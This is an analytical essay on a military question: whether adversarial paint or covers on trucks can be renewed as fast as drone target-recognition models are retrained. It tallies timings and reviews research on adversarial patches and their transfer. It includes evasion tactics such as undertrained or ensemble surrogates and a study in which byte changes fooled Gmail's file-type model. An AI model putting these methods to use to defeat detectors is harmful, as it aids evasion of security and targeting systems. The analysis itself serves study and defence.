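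Ukrainian companies generally train small models on small datasets. Attack drones carry cheap chips that cannot run a large model, and the Avengers team found that several specialised models were much more accurate on drone footage than one general model. CSIS's interviewees also valued small models because engineers can retrain them quickly. However, a company with separate models for a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a high-flying reconnaissance drone may have to repair and test each one.

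The Institute for the Study of War noted in June 2025 that people still had to modify and train the models for new or complex environments. The models do not update themselves in flight. How often developers retrain them is not public. CSIS says Ukrainian engineers retrain "frequently" to keep up with decoys and camouflage. Brave1's spokesman spoke of continuous adaptation but declined to discuss specifics. Neither gives a value for U, the update interval.

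The best-documented retraining and deployment times come from the US Navy's Project AMMO, which updates the software that underwater drones use to recognise mines. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* claims that the project cut retraining from 12 months to six days, and deployment to the vehicles from six months to six days. Domino is the project's main software supplier. Defense and Munitions gives earlier figures of two weeks for each step.

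Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, demonstrated a 97 per cent cut in update time at an exercise in autumn 2023. If an update originally took six months, it would now take five or six days. Latent AI, another supplier, advertises an 18-fold reduction, which would bring six months down to about ten days. All these numbers come from organisations with an interest in the project's success, but they roughly agree. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* reports that the Navy has also funded this work through a $99.7 million contract with Domino in 2026, for software intended for the Strait of Hormuz.

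Project AMMO is useful evidence that a military can retrain and deploy a detector in about two weeks. It's weaker evidence about D, because the figures leave out the time needed to discover that the old model was failing, and because detecting sea mines is a different problem from detecting trucks on a road. The process went from a year to days, so a lack of computing power was probably never what slowed it. Most of the year must have been spent moving data, coordinating contractors and getting approval.

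Testing takes time even for a small model. The Avengers team keeps a validation set of images that no model has trained on. For a given Russian tank, the set includes images of it in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net. To test a repair, the team would have to add pictures of the new pattern to this set and keep them out of training, since a model can memorise the examples it has seen. The team would therefore need more sightings of the pattern than for training alone. The testers must also check that the repaired model still finds ordinary trucks and doesn't flag too many civilian ones.

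Retrained models could have to wait for trials on a test range. Ukraine's Iron Range, where manufacturers test new equipment with soldiers, received nearly 750 applications in its first year and ran more than 550 tests, or about 11 a week. It would become a bottleneck if every retrained model had to go there, but a developer can run most checks on recorded video. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* makes a similar case for automated testing of the Aegis warship combat system, claiming that it has cut updates from months to days or hours. That is a manufacturer's claim about radar, and a warship has far more room for computers than an FPV drone.

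### Review of changed weapon software

Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, but the United States does, and its rules show how official review might lengthen D in another army. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, or the countermeasures it is likely to face, "substantially differ" from those covered by the earlier approval.

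Retraining on one new paint scheme would probably not meet that test if the original approval already anticipated camouflage, but a new algorithm built to defeat a class of adversarial attacks might. The directive sets no time limit for the review, so an analyst cannot account for it by adding a fixed number of days.

Many drones would not need the senior review, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, meaning those that engage only targets an operator has selected. The exemption covers terminal guidance, as well as target recognition that only points out possible targets to a person. A drone ordered to find and hit any truck on a road would count as autonomous, because a general class of target does not qualify as an operator's selection.

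Even exempt weapons must be tested after a software change to confirm that critical safety features still work. But the directive also promotes speed. Testers must confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and must use automated tools whenever feasible. Developers must also design AI weapons to withstand adversarial attacks.

The senior review may matter less in practice than on paper. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised a provision that lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The organisation also quoted a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it.

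The rules may also change soon. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September, and annual reviews are to follow, according to Small Wars Journal. No revised text seems to have appeared publicly by early December.

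### Getting the new model onto the drones

Once the model is trained, engineers compress it and convert it to a format the drone's chip can run, then check that it is still fast and accurate enough. Latent AI does this work in Project AMMO. A company whose modules use several different chips has to repeat the work for each one.

Litnarovych reports that updates to The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module install "in minutes". This is the maker's claim, and it is plausible for one drone already on a bench. At five minutes each, updating 1,000 drones would take one technician 83 hours, or about two working weeks. A unit can shorten this by updating only the drones it will fly that day.

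Zvook's engineers can update every station remotely because the stations stay switched on and connected. A drone in a crate is switched off and offline, so somebody has to unpack it, power it up and install the right version, and the crew needs to know that a new version exists. Project AMMO's underwater drones can receive new software when they return from a mission, but a one-way attack drone must be updated before its only flight.

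If nobody updates drones in the field, the new vision model arrives only with new deliveries. Suppose a brigade holds 45 days' supply and always uses the oldest drones first. It will fly only the old model for 45 days after the first updated delivery. If it instead takes drones from the store at random, half the drones it flies will carry the new model after about 31 days. Heavy fighting speeds this up because it empties the store faster, while units on a quiet stretch of front may keep old software for months.

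Several versions from several companies will therefore be in use at once. D ends when most of the drones that search for targets can recognise the pattern, so the fastest company doesn't determine it. If three companies each supply a third of those drones and finish their updates after two weeks, six weeks and six months, D is six weeks.

Ukrainian drones are modular, so one update could reach many kinds of aircraft. The Fourth Law told CSIS that dozens of manufacturers had integrated its modules. If a type of drone doesn't yet have a recognition module, ZIR needs several weeks to a month to fit its kit, because each type requires manual adjustment. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to keep Russia from copying it, so a brigade's own programmers probably cannot repair a model while they wait for the supplier.

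### Adding up the response time

The table gives a rough range for a Ukrainian drone fleet that already has target recognition and faces an adversarial pattern that retraining can defeat. The fast and slow cases are estimates based on the evidence above.

| Step | Fast case (days) | Slow case (days) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | 2 | 60 | Assumed; Zhang and colleagues give no number |
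| Gathering images | 3 | 14 | Zvook's week, roughly halved and doubled |
| Labelling and cleaning | 1 | 7 | About 25 hours of work, plus delays in the slow case |
| Training and testing | 2 | 14 | A small model; Project AMMO's earlier two weeks |
| Loading and reaching most drones | 5 | 45 | Updates in the field; waiting for old stock to run out |
| **Total (D)** | **13** | **140** | |

The three middle steps take six to 35 days in total, which fits the "days to weeks" that Zhang and colleagues allow for devising a fix. This total excludes the weeks they allow for training people, because a crew can use an updated model in the same way as the old one. An army that responded to the pattern with new tactics would have to add those weeks.

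The steps are unlikely to all be slow at once, so 140 days is high for a pattern that people notice within two months. But a discreet pattern could go unnoticed for much longer, so 140 days isn't an upper limit. The 13-day figure depends on somebody spotting the pattern almost immediately, the developers already having access to the footage, and units installing the update instead of waiting for new drones.

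In the slow case, updating drones in the field within five days would cut D from 140 days to 100. Noticing the pattern after ten days instead of 60 would save more time, cutting D from 140 days to 90, and the army could do that by paying a few people to watch footage in which its software had found nothing.

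## How long it takes to make, field and replace an attack

For a fleet of trucks, the attacker's renewal time, R, ends when most of them carry a working replacement pattern, just as D ends when most drones carry the new model. Before then, the attacker has to notice the failure, find out roughly what software the drones now use, compute a new pattern, check it outdoors, produce it and put it on the trucks. Researchers usually publish how well their adversarial patterns worked rather than how long they took to make, so the best timings for the last steps come from army paint shops.

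### From a rough idea of the model to a pattern

The attacker may not need to know much about the model, since black-box attacks did nearly as much damage as white-box ones in Zhang and colleagues' test on small images. Learning more about it could take a long time if that requires recovering a drone with readable software, and no one has published timings for this step.

An attacker who relies on a surrogate needs labelled pictures to train it. Some are freely available for ordinary vehicles. Woo and Lee used a public collection of more than 25,000 pictures to adapt a general-purpose detector to overhead views. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, rendered 12,562 aerial views of a simulated city in a game engine instead of filming real ones. An army hiding its own trucks can also film them from its drones whenever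 it likes, whereas the defenders have to wait for the trucks to appear in their footage.

Computing the pattern probably takes hours. Woo and Lee did all their work on a computer with one consumer graphics card, an RTX 4070, but gave no running time. Shrestha and colleagues adjusted each of their main patterns 3,000 times. At an assumed two seconds per adjustment, one pattern would take an hour and 40 minutes. Zhang and colleagues give a computing time only for disguising speech from transcription software, which took about a minute for each second of audio.

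Skilled people may need several attempts, which can turn hours of work into days. In one run by Shrestha and colleagues, the calculation went wrong and produced a pattern that worked no better than an ordinary decal. The same model proved vulnerable only after they diagnosed the fault and changed the method.

It's also much harder to compute one pattern for a whole fleet than for a single photograph. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 simulated overhead views, and all 24 fooled the model. A single printable pattern meant to work on any vehicle from any height fooled it in only ten of those views. An army has to use the general pattern because it can't know what view a drone will have.

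### RAND's flights over a Jeep

Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches outdoors on a remote property with dense foliage, open high desert and a few buildings. They drove a Jeep Wrangler around the property while a professional drone photographer filmed from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed some patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. To give the attack its best chance, they computed the patches with full knowledge of the three target detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images.

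Outdoors, the models located the unpatched Jeep in most frames, although one often mistook it for a building. Two of the models split the patched Jeep into two objects when it was viewed from a height of 100 feet. Above about that height, the patches lost the effect they had shown in digital tests.

The team blamed several practical obstacles. An attacker can't control the distance or angle from which a drone films, and shifting light and partial cover change how the pattern looks. A larger pattern can be seen from farther away, but the team estimated that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take a patch at least as big as a football field, which is too big to use on a moving vehicle.

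The team also calculated that, in video at 30 frames a second, even a patch with a 99 per cent success rate would let the software find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that each frame is an independent chance to detect the vehicle. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

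Attack drones come much closer than surveillance aircraft, but a small patch may still not fool them. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 30 metres in about a second. By then its software has probably chosen the truck, since makers claim recognition from as far as a kilometre away. A pattern needs larger shapes to work earlier in the approach. By simple proportion, a camera can make out a shape ten times as wide from ten times as far away. The pattern would therefore have to cover much of the truck, which makes it slower to produce and apply.

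### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

Woo and Lee's results are more encouraging for an attacker. They tested roof patches made of coated paper, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, on three cars, filming from about 40 metres up beside a street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. On the street, a roof patch cut the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level, even when the car was moving. In the car park, confidence fell to 21 per cent of normal in the shade, but only to 51 and 75 per cent in two tests in the sun.

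The patches behind those figures were made with full knowledge of the detector's weights, and the detector's design dates from 2018. Lower confidence also doesn't always mean the software misses the car. The table of outdoor results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the flights may be several years older than the paper.

Shrestha and colleagues found much weaker effects. Their main tests simulated a two-metre roof decal. Seen from almost directly overhead, it fooled one model 69 per cent of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but less than 4 per cent of the time above 50 metres. Angle mattered just as much. Averaged over all heights, the decal worked 29 per cent of the time when the camera looked nearly straight down and never when it was more than 60 degrees from vertical. A drone diving at a truck from the side would often view it from an angle at which the decal had no effect.

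That model was a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. The decals barely affected the four other detectors the team tried, which draw boxes around objects. Their failure rate was at most 2.6 percentage points higher with the computed decals than with an ordinary decal of the same size.

The team then printed a decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights, the detector found the vehicle every time. With so few photographs, the decal's true success rate could be as high as 13 per cent. The decal worked once, in a photograph taken from closer up. Somebody had incorrectly reassembled the printed frame for measuring the camera's position, so the team had to work out distances from the known length of the model vehicles.

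Testing the pattern on the right kind of vehicle also matters, because a pattern tested only on cars could make an army's trucks easier to find. On a simulated box truck, the segmentation model normally missed much of the plain roof. Adding a decal gave the model something to recognise, so it found more of the truck. Even a plain grey square had this effect in 96 per cent of the views.

Full paint schemes are more relevant to drones that approach from the side. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes tests of such schemes in a driving simulator, from eight angles of elevation and at every two degrees around the car. Repeating those views outdoors, at least 1,440 in all, would take a great deal of flying. The real-world tests used 1:24 scale models of an Audi, about 20 centimetres long. Models that small are quick to cover, so tests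 like these don't show how long it takes to cover a full-size vehicle, which is the slowest part of fielding a pattern.

### Producing the pattern and painting the trucks

Ordinary military repainting gives a better idea of how long that part takes. In 2017 a US armoured brigade in Germany repainted its tan vehicles green. Desinor, in *3ABCT equipment going green for Atlantic Resolve*, quotes a company commander as saying that each tank took three days. Soldiers washed the tank and let it dry for 12 hours, painted for another 12, and left the paint to cure for 12 more. The brigade had more than 400 combat vehicles and expected to finish over the next few months, during each battalion's maintenance periods.

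Temporary paint was the quicker method. *USAG Bavaria readies fleet for journey home* (Vestal, 2017) reports that conventional painting took four or five days, cost nearly €5,000 per vehicle and required contractors. The temporary paint saved more than €1,000 per vehicle, and soldiers could apply it themselves. Workers could remove it with hot, high-pressure water in an hour or two, which would help an army that expected to change its pattern often.

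The brigade used only one colour, but a pattern also has to go in the right places. At Fort Stewart in Georgia, painters drew the standard camouflage on by hand. Baltos (2021) reports in *Army vehicles get camo'd up at the paint booth* that taping, applying a base coat and painting the pattern took one and a half to two and a half days per vehicle. A computed pattern could be more intricate. Printing it on adhesive vinyl would avoid the drawing, but somebody would still have to clean each truck and apply the vinyl.

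Good organisation can speed up repainting. The U.S. Army's *405th AFSB’s innovative, diverse and expert workforce supports USAREUR-AF missions* describes a programme in which an assembly line cut the time to about half what planners had expected. Shortages can cancel out such gains, however. The U.S. Army's *AFSBn-Italy supports EAS equipment painting mission* describes a workshop that had cleaned, masked and partly painted its first vehicle but then had to wait two weeks for brown paint.

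Painters couldn't safely substitute another colour in a computed pattern. Shrestha and colleagues computed patterns from three random sets of eight colours, with similar brightness and vividness but different hues, and success rates ranged from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent. A workshop that lacked one of the colours would have to wait for it or ask for a new pattern in the colours it had.

The clearest difference between repainting a truck and updating a drone is the labour required. *13 ESC paints vehicles, signals end of desert era* (Nevitt, 2022) describes a team of about ten soldiers, plus contractors, who had 19 days to paint nearly 40 vehicles a single colour. That is almost five soldier-days per vehicle, not counting the contractors. At five minutes per drone, one technician could update several hundred drones in the same working time. Once engineers have trained a model, each copy costs almost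 nothing, while each truck needs more paint or vinyl.

These jobs were done in peacetime, to a standard that an army at war might not bother with. A crew with rollers and two tins of paint could probably cover a truck in an afternoon, especially if they didn't have to follow a computed design.

### Improvised paint

A crew that invents its own pattern doesn't need to know anything about the drone's model. It can skip the surrogate model and the computing, and use whatever paint is available. In June 2026, RFE/RL saw a swirling black-and-white scheme on a Russian truck only days after images of the first striped trucks began circulating online.

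The paint may be less effective because nobody has fitted it to a model. Woo and Lee's digital tests included a random patch, which allows a rough comparison. The detector's accuracy score was 56 per cent on untouched pictures, 20 per cent with the random patch on the roof and 6 per cent with a computed one. By this measure, the random patch had about 70 per cent of the computed patch's effect. But it cut the detector's confidence by only 29 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the computed patch.

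Shrestha and colleagues likewise found that between half and nine-tenths of the small effect on their detectors came from just having an object on the roof. Neither study tested stripes across a whole truck. But if random paint gives even half the protection of a computed pattern, an army may prefer having it this week to waiting a month for something better. Improvised paint is harder to improve when it fails, though, because a crew without a surrogate model can only guess what to change.

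### Noticing that the pattern has failed

By the earlier estimate, it takes about 430 trips by painted trucks and as many by plain ones to tell whether a pattern is halving losses from 10 per cent of trips to 5. A depot sending out 20 painted and 20 plain trucks a day would need about three weeks. If the pattern had already failed, the depot would lose about 43 painted trucks in that time. A smaller unit sending out five of each a day would need almost three months.

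Recovered drones or published strike videos could reveal the failure sooner. An army could also avoid the problem by replacing its patterns on a schedule, but it would waste some paint and labour on patterns that still worked.

### Whether renewal can keep up with retraining

The table gives a rough range of R for a fleet of 40 trucks that carry a computed pattern. The estimates assume that one paint shop does the work.

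| Step | Fast case (days) | Slow case (days) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | 5 | 90 | Assumed; a published video, or five painted trips a day |
| Learning about the model and updating the surrogate | 2 | 30 | Assumed; no published timing |
| Computing the pattern | 1 | 3 | Hours of computing, plus failed runs |
| Checking it outdoors | 1 | 7 | Assumed; no published timing |
| Getting paint or vinyl | 1 | 14 | The two-week wait for brown paint |
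| Applying it to most of the trucks | 5 | 20 | Nevitt's rate, doubled or halved |
| **Total (R)** | **15** | **164** | |

Faster computers would hardly change these totals, because computing takes at most three days. The range is also close to the 13 to 140 days estimated for D. Once each side has noticed its problem, the attacker needs another 10 to 74 days and the defender another 11 to 80. So for a small fleet, attackers can plausibly renew patterns as fast as defenders retrain models. A brigade may have to use up its old drones before it gets a new model, which reduces the defender's advantage in copying software.

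For large fleets, the claim is much weaker. At Nevitt's rate of about two vehicles a day, one shop would take more than three months to paint half of a fleet of 400 trucks, even in a plain colour. Ten shops could do it in about ten days, but the army would need ten times as many painters, and the trucks would be off the road while being painted. Zhang and colleagues doubted that an enemy would keep repainting a patch as big as a football field if the other side could detect each version within days. A truck is far smaller, but repainting hundreds of them raises the same doubt.

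Removable covers would narrow the gap. Clay (2025) reports in *A SOLDIER-LED SOLUTION* that soldiers need about 30 minutes to put a camouflage net over a combat vehicle, and that new mounts halve the time and the number of people needed. A factory could print new covers while the old pattern still worked, and truck crews could change them without a paint shop.

Ordinary nets suit parked vehicles, but drones often attack trucks on the move. In August 2025 the US Army was still looking for a camouflage system for moving vehicles, according to Minadeo (2025) in *Combat vehicles need camo on the move, Army says*. Covers that travel with the vehicle do exist. Army Recognition's *Denmark Equips its CV90 with Saab Barracuda Camouflage System to Enhance Stealth* describes Danish soldiers fitting them to infantry fighting vehicles in February 2025. They hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor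 but don't carry adversarial patterns. Loose cloth would also wrinkle and flap, and the attacker would have to allow for that when computing a pattern.

If an army had a second set of patterned covers in storage, R would be only the time it takes to notice the failure and swap the covers. The fast case would fall from 15 days to about six. The slow case would still be more than 90 days, because stored covers don't shorten the time it takes to notice that the old ones have failed. These savings depend on the stored pattern working against the new model, which the defender may have trained after the covers were printed.

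## Whether an attack still works after the model is retrained

Whether stored covers still work when crews unpack them depends on the survival rate, s, which is the chance that a pattern still works after one routine retraining. Researchers seldom measure s directly. They usually measure transfer, which is whether an attack made for one model also works on another. The second model may have only a little extra training, or it may have a completely different design.

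An attack still works after retraining if the old and new models make the same mistake. The attacker computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the model's loss fastest, and changes the image in that direction. The new model has its own gradient for the same image. If the change is small and the two gradients are equally long, the attack keeps a share of its effect equal to the cosine of the angle between them. It keeps all of its effect if the gradients point the same way and none if they are at right angles. Retraining that barely changes the gradient's direction will leave the attack working, even if it makes the model more accurate.

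### Further training from the existing weights

The mildest way to update a model is to continue training it from its current weights. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, trained models on handwritten digits and small photographs, saving a copy after each pass through the training data. They then made attacks on the copies from the three passes before the last and tried them on the finished model. These attacks kept more than 93 per cent of their effect, a larger share than attacks from models with different random starting weights. This is probably because the weights, and so the model's boundaries between classes, change little between late passes.

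That figure covers one small step. Early in training, when the weights were changing quickly, old attacks soon became useless. Twenty updates to a drone's model could similarly add up to enough change to stop an attack pattern from working, even if each update is too small to do so alone.

Training a large vision model from scratch is expensive, so developers have good reason to update in small steps. *TRAP* (2026) points out that they commonly adapt a public model to their own data, and an attacker can download the same public model. The paper tests whether attacks carry over between the two models, using patches that mislead robot-control software. One attack succeeded 48 per cent of the time on the adapted model it was designed for and also worked to some degree on the public one. An attacker at the front would need the opposite transfer, from the public model to the adapted one.

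### New random starting weights

Training from scratch begins with random weights, and two runs on the same pictures can reach the same accuracy with very different final weights. The two models mostly agree on images like the training pictures, because both runs reduced the loss on those. They may disagree on images unlike any in the training set, such as those a computed pattern produces.

The attacks by Zhang and colleagues on small everyday images give an early measure of how much this matters. The team tried three levels of knowledge between white-box and black-box against the same model. That model labelled 73 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

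| What the attacker has | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Share of the full-knowledge effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and design | 65 | 100% |
| Training data and design | 63 | 97% |
| Design only | 58 | 89% |
| Training data only | 57 | 88% |
| None of these | 55 | 85% |

The second row is the closest to retraining from scratch on the same data. The attacker's stand-in model has the same training data and design as the target, so only the weights differ, and the attack loses just two points.

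This probably overstates how well a pattern on a truck would survive. The model was small and not very accurate. The team altered the images digitally, so printing, distance and light did not weaken the attack. They also used a quick method that takes a single step along the gradient, which may fit an attack less closely to one model than a longer calculation would. Zhang and colleagues warned that results would vary from case to case, and they recommended that the US Department of Defense run similar tests on the models it uses.

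Miller and Vosoughi (2020) showed in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* that an attack can fit its surrogate too closely. They made attacks on a fully trained surrogate and tried them on a separately trained model of the same design, whose accuracy fell from about 95 per cent to 16. When they used a copy of the surrogate from partway through its training, accuracy fell to 2 per cent. They attribute this to the early copy's simpler decision boundary, which has fewer of the local quirks that another model wouldn't share. An attacker who wants a pattern to outlast updates may therefore do better with a partly trained surrogate, even though it is less accurate.

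### Gmail's malware detector

The most thorough test of a model in daily use comes from email security. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify each attachment's file type, so that the right specialised malware scanner can check it. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the wrong scanner examines it and may miss any malware. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how easily an attacker could cause such mistakes and whether retraining would stop them.

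The team used 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from its beginning, middle and end. Google had published the model, and Gmail was running the same weights, so the team could plan its attack with full knowledge of the model. Changing five bytes fooled Magika on 90 per cent of the files. A separate test covered seven common file types and required the altered files to still work normally, and there it took 13 bytes to reach 90 per cent. With Gmail's permission, the team also removed the extension from a malicious PDF, to get past simpler checks, and sent it through Gmail to an account the team controlled.

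The obvious remedy was to retrain Magika and keep the new weights private. To test this, the team trained its own versions on a collection of 20 million files from a similar source. The versions differed in random starting weights and in the order of the training data. An attack computed on one version fooled another only 35 per cent of the time, even when it changed ten bytes. On these figures, retraining from scratch would have stopped about three in five of the attacks that had worked before, even if nobody knew about them.

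The attacker could recover most of that loss by training more surrogates and computing each attack against all of them together. This averages the models' gradients, which tends to cancel out the quirks of individual models and leave the weaknesses they share. Even one extra surrogate helped, and with many, the success rate approached that of a direct attack on the target.

The team also tried changing the model's design and the positions of the bytes it reads. Both changes made transfer harder for an attacker with one surrogate. But when the attacker trained up to 4,096 surrogates with varied byte positions, attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. An army is unlikely to train thousands of truck detectors, but it could train a dozen small ones with modest effort.

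The defence that worked scrambled the bytes with a secret key, using one round of a standard encryption method, before the model read them. Against it, an attacker with 512 surrogates had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. Gmail adopted the defence. Nasr and colleagues said it was unclear whether scrambling would suit tasks with subtler patterns. Classifying camera images may well be such a task, because a vision model depends on neighbouring pixels staying together.

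We can't apply the 35 per cent figure directly to painted trucks. A malware file arrives exactly as the attacker left it, while dust, glare and motion change how paint appears on camera. The malware attacker can also easily change more bytes, send test files and see which ones get through. A truck's owners have a limited surface to paint and, as we assumed in the earlier estimates of R, little idea of whether the paint worked.

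Other differences from the malware study make the truck's pattern more likely to survive retraining. The team computed a separate attack for each file and tried to change as few bytes as possible, so many attacks may have only just crossed the old model's boundary. A pattern for a truck has to work from many angles, so it may depend less on the quirks of a single model. The drone's developers may also continue from their existing weights instead of starting again. The malware result is best read as a warning that retraining can break most attacks by accident, even when the data and design stay almost the same.

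### New training data

New footage seems to weaken an attack only a little if it shows the same kinds of objects. In Zhang and colleagues' test, an attacker who knew the model's design but had to collect new data still caused 58 points of damage, compared with 63 for one who had the original data. When the team blurred the training images of an attacker who had neither the design nor the original data, to imitate a different camera, the attack lost another two points. Models that learn to recognise trucks from different pictures apparently learn many of the same features, and so share many of the same weaknesses.

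Retraining is much more likely to defeat an adversarial pattern if the new data includes images of it. Suppose developers retrain the model every month on whatever the drones have filmed, and some of the trucks in that footage have the pattern painted on them. If annotators label those trucks correctly, the routine update also gives the model a little training against the pattern, even though nobody planned it. A pattern on one truck in a hundred may keep working for a long time. Painting the whole fleet protects more trucks at first, but it also gives developers more of the images that would teach the model to detect them.

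This matters most for improvised paint such as stripes, which depends on a gap in the training pictures rather than particular weights. For such paint, s should stay high until the training data contains enough striped trucks, though no experiment has tested this.

### A new version or a different design

Many fast detectors belong to the YOLO ("you only look once") family, whose developers release new versions often. A drone maker who moves to a newer version changes both the design and the weights. The versions still have much in common, since they locate and classify objects in a single pass, and developers usually start from copies already trained on the same public pictures. Faster R-CNN, an older design, first proposes regions that might contain objects and then classifies each one.

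*AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches that hide pedestrians from roadside cameras. A patch computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87 per cent of the time against YOLOv2, but patches from YOLO models succeeded only 4 to 30 per cent of the time against Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. The results also depended on the direction of transfer. Patches from D-DETR, a detector built on the transformer design used in language models, worked against YOLO models about 74 per cent of the time, while YOLO patches worked against D-DETR only 16 to 62 per cent of the time. An attacker who doesn't know the design of a drone's detector might therefore do better with a surrogate from outside the YOLO family.

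The clearest test of unchanged patches on successive versions of a detector comes from video games. Some cheating software uses a detector to find opponents on the screen and aim at them. In *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs*, Shaikh, Ni and Dacier (2026) made patches that such software would mistake for a player, so that a game could catch cheaters when they shot at the patches. They computed the patches on YOLO11 and then tried them on YOLO12 and YOLO26.

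Patch size made a large difference. The largest patches, 30 pixels wide in a 640-by-640-pixel image, scored at least 97 out of 100 on the original model, YOLO11, 92 on YOLO12 and 90 on YOLO26. The smallest, 10 pixels wide, scored 57 on YOLO11, 21 on YOLO12 and 46 on YOLO26. The trend was uneven, because 20-pixel patches did nearly as well as the largest ones on YOLO11 but fell to 69 on YOLO12 and 48 on YOLO26. A larger patch can hold more features, so it can probably lose some of its effect when the model changes and still work. If the same holds for vehicles, paint over a whole truck should stay effective longer than a patch on its roof.

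But these patches create a false detection, and doing that once is easier than hiding a real truck in every frame. The model also received the patches' pixels unaltered. When Shaikh and colleagues put patches on objects inside the game world, where distance and lighting affected them, the results became too unreliable to use.

Camouflage that covers more of the target seems to transfer between YOLO versions too. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tests patterns of irregular coloured cells on images of people. The patterns cut the accuracy of various YOLO detectors by a little over a third on average, relative to reference patterns. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer among versions from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9, and successful transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. The barrier that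 *AdvSerial* found may therefore depend on how the attacker computes the patch.

Physical patterns can also transfer, at least at close range. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares patches computed and tested digitally with patches learned and tested in a real scene. Patches aimed at Faster R-CNN lowered detectors' confidence by an average of 39 per cent in the digital tests and 52 per cent in the physical ones. One such patch on a potted plant lowered Faster R-CNN's confidence by 42 per cent and stopped the much newer YOLOv11 from detecting the plant. Results for a stop sign were mixed.

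Some attacks hardly transfer to other models. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that a patch is practically useful only against the model it was trained on. In tests on models that label every pixel of a street scene, one patch lowered its target model's score from 0.90 to 0.79, but affected the other models about as much as a patch of random noise did. The effect was small even on the target model, so there wasn't much to transfer.

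An attacker can't easily tell in advance which of these cases applies. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular attack would fool an unseen model. Average transfer rates are therefore a poor guide for an army that plans to put one pattern on all its trucks. Even if nine in ten patterns still work after an update, the army has a one-in-ten chance of losing all its protection at once.

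### Retraining on the attack itself

Training the new model on examples of the pattern directly removes the mistake it shared with the old one. Zhang and colleagues' radar detector recovered almost completely from the corner reflectors after this kind of training. Camera detectors also recover, but less fully, and how much they recover depends heavily on what the defender puts in the training set.

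In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) computed a patch that hid people from YOLOv10, retrained the detector on the patch, computed a new patch against the retrained detector, and repeated the cycle through five retrainings. They ran one version of the experiment with a single new patch in each round and another with three.

During training, their software pasted a patch onto each person in an existing set of labelled pictures with a 25 per cent probability, so they didn't have to collect photographs of people carrying the patches. One clean image of a pattern can supply thousands of training examples this way, which could shorten the defender's wait for footage. This would be harder with paint that wraps around a truck, because the developers would need to know how the pattern looks from every side.

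Every retrained detector did better than the original against the first patch. But detectors that trained only on the latest patches became worse against earlier ones. An army that kept its old patterns could exploit this by reusing one after the defender had retrained on newer patches. The problem disappeared when Bayer and colleagues kept all the earlier patches in the training set, which is easy for a defender who has saved them.

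Variety in the training data also helps against patterns that the defender hasn't seen. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, assembled 94,000 images containing 94 types of patch. They retrained three defences that detect adversarial patches on 60 per cent of the images, or about 600 per type, and then tested them on two types of patch that weren't in the set.

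| Defence | First unseen patch: person-detection score before and after | Second unseen patch: score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4 → 71 | 34 → 64 |
| Adyolo | 18 → 22 | 8 → 38 |
| NAPGuard | 52 → 73 | 50 → 71 |

All three defences improved, but Adyolo still failed badly. The 600 images per type aren't really comparable with the thousands that Humphreys expected developers to need for striped trucks, because the defences learned from 94 types at once and the researchers had added the patches digitally.

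A defender may take months to notice a discreet pattern. In the same tests, patches that looked like natural images got past most of the defences, but they were weak attacks to begin with. Detectors with no defence scored 71 and 73 on people with these patches, compared with 34 to 44 for three conspicuous kinds. A pattern that passes for ordinary camouflage may last longer simply because it has less effect on the detector.

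### Fresh attacks on the retrained model

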